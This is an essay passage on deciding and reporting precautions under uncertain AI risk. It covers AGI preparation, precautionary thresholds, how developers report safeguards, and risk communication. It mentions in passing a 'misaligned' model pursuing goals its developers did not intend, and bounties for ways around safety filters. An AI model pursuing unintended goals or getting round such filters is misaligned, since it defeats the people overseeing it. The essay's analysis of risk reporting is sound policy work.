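### Preparing early for AGI

Governments could prepare for AGI now instead of relying on warnings. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues sets out the arguments for and against assuming AGI will come soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If governments prepare now and AGI arrives only in 2050, they will have hired technical experts and learned to test AI systems earlier than necessary, but they will probably have benefited from both in the meantime.

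Opponents argue that preparation can involve much more than hiring experts. Strict rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on open-source models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules might also prevent people from using AI defensively, such as to find security flaws before criminals do. Money spent on preparation would also be unavailable for present-day problems.

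These arguments are partly about different policies, which is why Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. The risk-reduction formula supports this preference if C is the net cost. Suppose a government team that tests AI models costs $50 million a year and brings $40 million in benefits even if AGI is decades away. Its net cost is $10 million, so the probability needed to justify it is a fifth of what it would be if C were the full cost. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), which is about warnings of abrupt climate change, points out that a warning is superfluous when a precaution has no net cost, because people should take the precaution anyway.

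Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Sarma and colleagues give the example of strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI will come soon. Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers assumes that AGI will come later and that unemployment will rise slowly enough for governments to react. Even then, governments would need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to start before people lose their jobs.

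Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want this evidence to trigger policies automatically. AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, including professional exams, but no single one changed policy dramatically.

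They also compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. Planners look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle. Tetlock's objection applies here too, because calling a scenario "plausible" is a judgement of probability. A rough judgement may be enough to decide which plans to write, but it is less likely to be enough to decide whether to spend $100 billion on one of them.

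### Waiting for better evidence

Governments may also be able to wait until they know more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

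Whether to act now or wait for more evidence depends on how much harm could occur during the wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $100 billion in damage over the next ten years unless the government introduces a rule that costs $1 billion. A one-year study would show whether the danger is real. Acting now costs $1 billion. Waiting has an expected cost of $0.05 billion for the rule, which the government would then introduce only if the danger is real, plus the expected damage during the study.

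| Share of the damage that would occur during the study | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.55 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| 19% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Either |
| 30% | $1.55 billion | $1 billion | Act now |

The government should therefore wait if the damage would be spread evenly over the decade, even though the rule would be worth its cost if waiting weren't possible. The opposite mistake is to assume that no one should decide now because everyone will know more later, which Taleb and colleagues call the "delay fallacy". The table also depends on the study giving a clear answer. If it doesn't, the government will have accepted a year of danger without learning what it waited to find out.

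A temporary rule may be better than either choice. If the rule costs $0.1 billion a year and the government can repeal it after the study, adopting it now costs $0.1 billion in the first year and an average of about $0.05 billion after that, much less than the $0.55 billion expected cost of waiting. This assumes the government will repeal the rule if the danger turns out not to be real, and Bengio and colleagues are right to worry that it might not.

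### When no single probability seems justified

Someone who finds estimates of catastrophic risk too unreliable may be willing to give only a range, which philosophers and economists call an imprecise probability. There are several rules for making decisions with one. If the company in the earlier example can say only that the risk of $10 billion in damage is between 0.1% and 5%, then the safeguard, which cuts that risk by a fifth, prevents between $2 million and $100 million in damage on average.

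| Decision rule | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|
| Pay only if every probability in the range justifies it | $2 million |
| Minimize the expected cost, using a best guess of 1% | $20 million |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | $51 million |
| Assume the highest probability in the range | $100 million |

Regret here means how much worse the company's choice is, on average, than the best choice for a given probability. At a price of $51 million, buying the safeguard has a regret of $49 million if the risk is 0.1%, and not buying it has the same regret if the risk is 5%. At any lower price, buying it has the smaller maximum regret.

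Supporters of cautious rules can reply that a best guess of 1% is also arbitrary, and that a range at least shows how little anyone knows. But the company must still choose the ends of the range. If someone argues that the risk could be as high as 10%, the most the company would pay rises to $200 million under the most cautious rule and $101 million under the regret rule, while the other two amounts stay the same. A cautious rule therefore gives much influence to whoever proposes the highest number that others take seriously. The company could avoid choosing the ends by using the full range from 0% to 100%, but the most cautious rule would then treat disaster as certain.

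Cautious rules are most useful when people can defend a range of probabilities better than any single number inside it. For example, two well-supported models might give risks of 0.1% and 5%, with no good way to choose between them. The rules are less useful when the range is just a collection of guesses.

### Precautions that carry catastrophic risks

The precautionary principle is a more general rule for acting under uncertainty, but people use the name for very different ideas. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This weak version is compatible with the risk-reduction formula, since a 1% risk is far from certain and a measure is cost-effective if it prevents more harm than it costs.

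The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, much as Taleb and colleagues demand for systemic risks. Safety could be very hard to prove for a new AI model. Even after 30,000 independent trials without a disaster, a company could say with 95% confidence only that the risk per trial was below about one in 10,000. Whether that was safe enough would depend on how many times people used the model and how bad a disaster would be.

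A deeper problem is that precautions can have their own catastrophic risks. A long pause in AI development might delay vaccines that would have stopped a pandemic, or give less careful developers time to catch up. The strong principle would then forbid both continuing and pausing, since nobody can prove that either is safe. Restricting the principle to fat-tailed risks that multiply doesn't solve this problem, because pandemics are Taleb and colleagues' main example of such a risk.

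The formula can include these dangers if it uses the net reduction in risk. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raise the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.4 points. The net reduction is 0.6 points, and the pause is justified only if that outweighs its other costs. If the chance of a pandemic rose by 1.2 points instead, the pause would increase the net risk by 0.2 points and would not be justified even if it had no other costs.

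Opponents of precaution can misuse this argument as easily as supporters can misuse worst-case stories, because it takes little effort to imagine a disaster that faster AI progress might prevent. Both sides need to estimate the probability of their disaster and how much the policy would change it. These estimates will be rough, but the side effects of some precautions are much easier to limit than those of others. A six-week delay to fix a known security flaw is unlikely to affect the next pandemic, while a ten-year ban on advanced AI easily could.

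## How should a probability and a precautionary decision be reported?

A decision-maker who acts on a small probability has to explain how likely the harm is and why they are acting anyway. If people hear only about the action, they may take it as evidence that the harm is likely, and the probability alone may leave them wondering why the decision-maker acted. AI developers now face this problem regularly, because they often add safeguards before they know whether a model needs them.

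### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard is meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared these safeguards because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, but it had ruled out the need for even stronger protections.

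Anthropic's policy requires a higher standard unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, so it didn't need proof of danger before acting. For Opus 4, it added software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who report ways around that software, and more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model. Anthropic said the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate questions, and that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

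OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published when it released the agent, gives mixed test results. It says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

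| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faulty laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | Above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile PhD expert | Below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Above the average human score of 40% | No better than earlier models |
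| Ten very hard questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct | An earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5 |

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI said its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together move a model across it. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review.

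Both companies separated what they knew from what they decided, but neither gave a probability. "No definitive evidence" could describe a 5% or a 70% chance that a model is dangerous. A government that wanted to weigh false alarms against missed dangers for itself would have had no probability to use. The companies also didn't say how they had weighed the harm of blocking legitimate research against the harm from a biological attack.

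### When a precaution starts to sound like a finding

OpenAI repeated this wording almost word for word for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In February 2026, it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High capability in cybersecurity for the first time. It again reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but said it couldn't rule this out. By July the wording was shorter. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces its three models as ones OpenAI is "treating" as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology. Readers have to notice the word "treating" to see that this is a decision about safeguards and not necessarily a finding.

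With its next model, Astra, OpenAI took precautions before it had confirming evidence. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" capability, the level above High. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. In further tests, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser and discovered two unknown flaws during a benchmark test. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

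OpenAI described its change of mind clearly, but readers can't tell how large it was, because the company might have put the chance of a Critical capability at 10% or at 80% in early August. A published probability would have shown how much the company learned from three weeks of testing. Publishing one for each such decision would also let outsiders check the company's calibration, because further testing settles some of these questions within weeks.

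Anthropic now distinguishes between two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at the first level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the CB-2 decision well. The company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, listed the weaknesses behind this judgement, and restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway. It had made the same choice for Claude Mythos 5, when it called its CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

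The card is less consistent about CB-1. Its executive summary says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A later section says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. The discussion of the virology tests says only that the model "may" cross it. Someone who read only the summary would therefore mistake a cautious assumption for a finding.

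Anthropic also says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This makes sense for Anthropic, because the answer wouldn't change its decision. But a developer about to release a similar model without those safeguards would want to know how likely the danger is.

A report on a precaution should also state what the precaution covers. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology safeguards had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. Anyone who had estimated the remaining risk from the original announcement would have assumed that the safeguards covered more than they did.

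### What "low" and "very low" can hide

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 also rates the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The rating rose from "very low" to "low", which the company attributes to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can raise a probability. For example, if a company was confident that a risk was 0.1%, and now thinks that 0.1% and 1.9% are equally plausible, its overall probability has risen to 1%. But greater uncertainty can also widen the range around a best estimate without changing the estimate, and readers can't tell from the word "low" which of these happened.

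Such words can also rest on very coarse evidence. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance".

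Someone who believed 0.5% and someone who believed 45% would both have chosen that answer. Five employees initially chose a higher one. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and METR warned that such selective follow-ups could push answers towards lower risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

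### When a percentage isn't a probability

Even an exact percentage can mislead if the report doesn't state what the percentage measures. The first version of the LEAP report, published in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

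Suppose one expert is sure that the panel will be divided, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 20% chance of truly rapid progress, in which case 95% of the panel would choose that scenario, and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case only 5% would. The second expert's expected share is

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%

Both experts answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 20% chance. A government that prepares for rapid progress whenever its probability exceeds 10% would prepare if it believed the second expert, but not if it believed the first. If the experts were reporting averages, then 23% is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the rapid scenario, which is of little use to a government.

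Critics pointed out the error online, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its announcement. The new wording is clumsier but describes the answers the experts gave. It states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

### How readers interpret risk statements

Psychologists have found that the seriousness of an event changes how people understand words like "unlikely". In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people to translate such words into numbers in medical scenarios. The answers depended on how common people thought a condition was and how severe it was. These influences are hard to separate because serious conditions are often rarer than mild ones.

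In three experiments, Harris and Corner (2011) avoided this problem in *Communicating Environmental Risks* by varying an event's severity without making it seem more or less common. People thought the same phrase meant a higher probability when the event was severe. Readers may therefore add their own caution when a forecaster calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", even if the forecaster added none.

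Adding numbers to probability words reduces misunderstanding but doesn't remove it. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted statements from the IPCC's climate reports. Readers took the probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When a numerical range appeared beside each word, readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished better between the words.

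Misreading a small risk as closer to 50% makes the danger seem larger, and so does the severity effect. Putting the IPCC's numerical ranges beside its words would help less with AI catastrophes than with most climate risks. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%. Both ranges include the median expert's estimate of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they would also include a risk a thousand times smaller.

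*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. The experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, showed 5,780 people facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. This is encouraging for forecasters who worry that publishing a range will make people trust them less, but the experiments mostly concerned measurements of the present, and readers may react differently to a range for the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

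The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments about icy roads. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a $6,000 penalty, so the threshold for salting was a one-in-six chance of freezing, or about 17%. Some participants saw only a temperature forecast, some also received advice about whether to salt, and others saw the probability of freezing.

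Participants who saw probabilities trusted the forecast more and made better decisions, salting roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants with ordinary forecasts grew reluctant to act, but those with probabilities were less affected. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) later varied the number of false alarms directly. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice, but adding a probability made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

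These results suggest that publishing a probability can reduce the cry-wolf effect. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" has less reason to feel misled when no ice forms. But the participants made many decisions and soon learned the result of each. An official who hears that a catastrophe has a 0.3% probability gets no such practice, and the experiments don't show how well people use probabilities that small.

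### From probabilities to warning levels

Weather services turn forecasts into warnings by combining the probability of a hazard with its severity. The UK Met Office uses a table that gives each combination of likelihood and impact a colour. Yellow means "be aware", amber "be prepared" and red "take action". *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a similar system with more precise rules, using heavy rain in Sydney as an example.

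The forecaster first estimates the probabilities that a day's rainfall will exceed 100, 150 and 200 millimetres, then classifies each as unlikely (under 10%), possible (10% to 40%), likely (40% to 70%) or very likely (70% or more). In the example, the chance of more than 100 millimetres is 66%, so the forecaster marks the "likely" cell in that column, then does the same for the other columns. The forecaster issues the highest warning level among the marked cells, which here is orange.

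Each severity category has to include the worse ones. Suppose a forecaster gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. If the categories were separate, all three would count as unlikely and nobody would receive a warning. But an 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, would trigger a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke avoid this inconsistency by asking for the chance of *at least* moderate rain, which is 27% in the first case and 11% in the second.

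They also require that the lowest likelihood category never trigger a warning. Severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so a system that warned about unlikely events would have to warn every day. AI developers risk the same problem when they act because they "cannot rule out" a capability. The phrase sets no minimum probability, and a company can almost never completely rule out a capability in a sufficiently advanced model. A rule such as "we add these safeguards if the probability is at least 2%" would be easier for outsiders to check. For a catastrophe, the upper limit of the lowest category would have to be far below 10%.

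A colour-coded warning table still needs a justification. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (2016), Economou, Stephenson and colleagues criticise the Met Office's rule because it was not derived from the costs of false alarms and misses. They propose writing down the loss for every combination of warning and outcome, then issuing the warning with the lowest expected loss. The table below applies this method to a hypothetical AI security service whose users face a 4% chance of a moderate incident and either a 1% or a 10% chance of a severe one.

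| Warning | Loss if no incident | Loss if moderate | Loss if severe | Expected loss, 1% chance of severe | Expected loss, 10% chance of severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 200 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Be prepared | 1 | 8 | 100 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Take action | 6 | 7 | 20 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The service should tell its users to be prepared in the first case and to take action in the second. Economou and colleagues tested their approach on two winters of rainfall in Devon, using losses they constructed for a generic user. The Met Office's tool issued fewer high-level warnings than their system, so the tool may not suit people who strongly want to avoid losses.

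### Scoring the forecast and checking the warning

Taggart and Wilke separate the forecast from the warning by telling forecasters to first mark the cells that match their probabilities, then issue the warning that follows from those cells. They also provide scoring functions under which forecasters get the best expected score by following these instructions.

A simple score of this kind adds up the single-step penalties from earlier sections, one for each boundary between likelihood categories. The Sydney boundaries are 10%, 40% and 70%. If the rain exceeds 100 millimetres, a forecaster who marked "likely" loses 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 points for being below the 70% boundary. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 points for being above the 10% and 40% boundaries.

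| Category marked | Penalty if rain exceeds 100 mm | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty for a belief of 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1.8 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Possible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Very likely | 0 | 1.2 | 0.41 |

Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the category that matches their beliefs. The colours don't affect the penalty, so a weather service could change a cell from yellow to orange without giving forecasters a reason to change their probabilities. A forecaster who wanted a stronger warning than the rules allowed would have to mark the wrong cell and expect a worse score, or openly ignore the cell's colour.

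This division is especially useful for AI catastrophes, because an auditor can check immediately whether a company followed its own rule at the probability it stated. The auditor can also ask whether the losses used to set the rule are reasonable. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency's position is weak if it can't put numbers on those losses and let outsiders examine them.

### A worked report

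In the following hypothetical report, an AI company has finished a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws and must decide whether to release it now or spend six weeks strengthening its safeguards.

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Event and date | Within 12 months of release, attackers use the model to cause at least $1 billion in damage. Three outside investigators, named in advance, will decide whether this happened. |
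| Probability | 2% if the company releases the model now, or 0.8% if it strengthens the safeguards first |
| Range | 0.5% to 6% for immediate release. These are the lowest and highest estimates from nine forecasters, and 2% is their median. |
| Basis | The model completed 3 of 20 simulated attacks on well-protected networks, and the company's previous model completed none. The rest is judgement, because the forecasters had no record of similar events to learn from. |
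| Assumed costs | The delay costs $40 million, including losses to customers. An attack of this size causes $5 billion in damage on average. |
| Action threshold | 1.3% |
| Action | Delay the release by six weeks |
| What would reverse it | A probability below 1.3%, or a change in one of the other assumptions large enough to make the delay cost more than it saves |

The company calculates the threshold with the formula for a precaution that removes only part of a risk. The extra work would cut the risk from 2% to 0.8%, a reduction of 60%, so the threshold is

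$40 million / (0.6 × $5 billion) = 1.3%

This corresponds to a cost ratio of about 74. At a probability of 2%, the delay prevents an average of $60 million in damage, which is $20 million more than it costs. The company applies the costs only at this step. Its forecasters gave their probabilities before seeing any cost figures, and the report states this so that readers don't suspect the 2% already includes a safety margin.

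The range matters because the threshold lies inside it. At 0.5% the delay would prevent only $15 million in damage on average, and at 6% it would prevent $180 million. The company should therefore say that some of its forecasters' estimates would support releasing the model now. It should publish both the 2% estimate and the 0.5% to 6% range, so that readers know which probability it used and how easily the decision could have gone the other way.

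The company can also calculate how far each assumption would have to move, with the others held fixed, before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

| Assumption | Value used | Release now if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 2% | Below 1.3% |
| Share of the risk that the delay removes | 60% | Below 40% |
| Average damage | $5 billion | Below $3.3 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $40 million | Above $60 million |

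The average damage is the weakest of these assumptions. It follows from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.25. If the exponent were 2, the average would be $2 billion, the threshold would rise to 3.3%, and the company should release the model now.

A government could apply its own costs to the same probabilities. It might count $20 billion in damage per attack, because it includes disruption to businesses that never used the model. Its threshold for delay would then be 0.33%, so it would want the delay even if the lowest of the nine forecasts were right.

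Most people will see only a sentence or two, which should also state the probability and the decision separately. The company could write: "We think there is about a 2% chance that releasing this model now would lead to an attack causing at least $1 billion in damage. That is unlikely, but the damage could be so large that we are taking six weeks to strengthen our safeguards." A reporter could still write a headline such as "Company delays dangerous model", but would have to leave out the probability.

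The report should also say when the precaution will end. If the work succeeds and the risk falls to 0.8%, another six-week delay that removed 60% of the remaining risk would prevent an average of $24 million in damage but cost $40 million, so the company should release the model. If new tests show that the risk is still 2%, the first delay did not reduce it, and the company would need a better reason than before to expect a second one to remove 60% of the risk.
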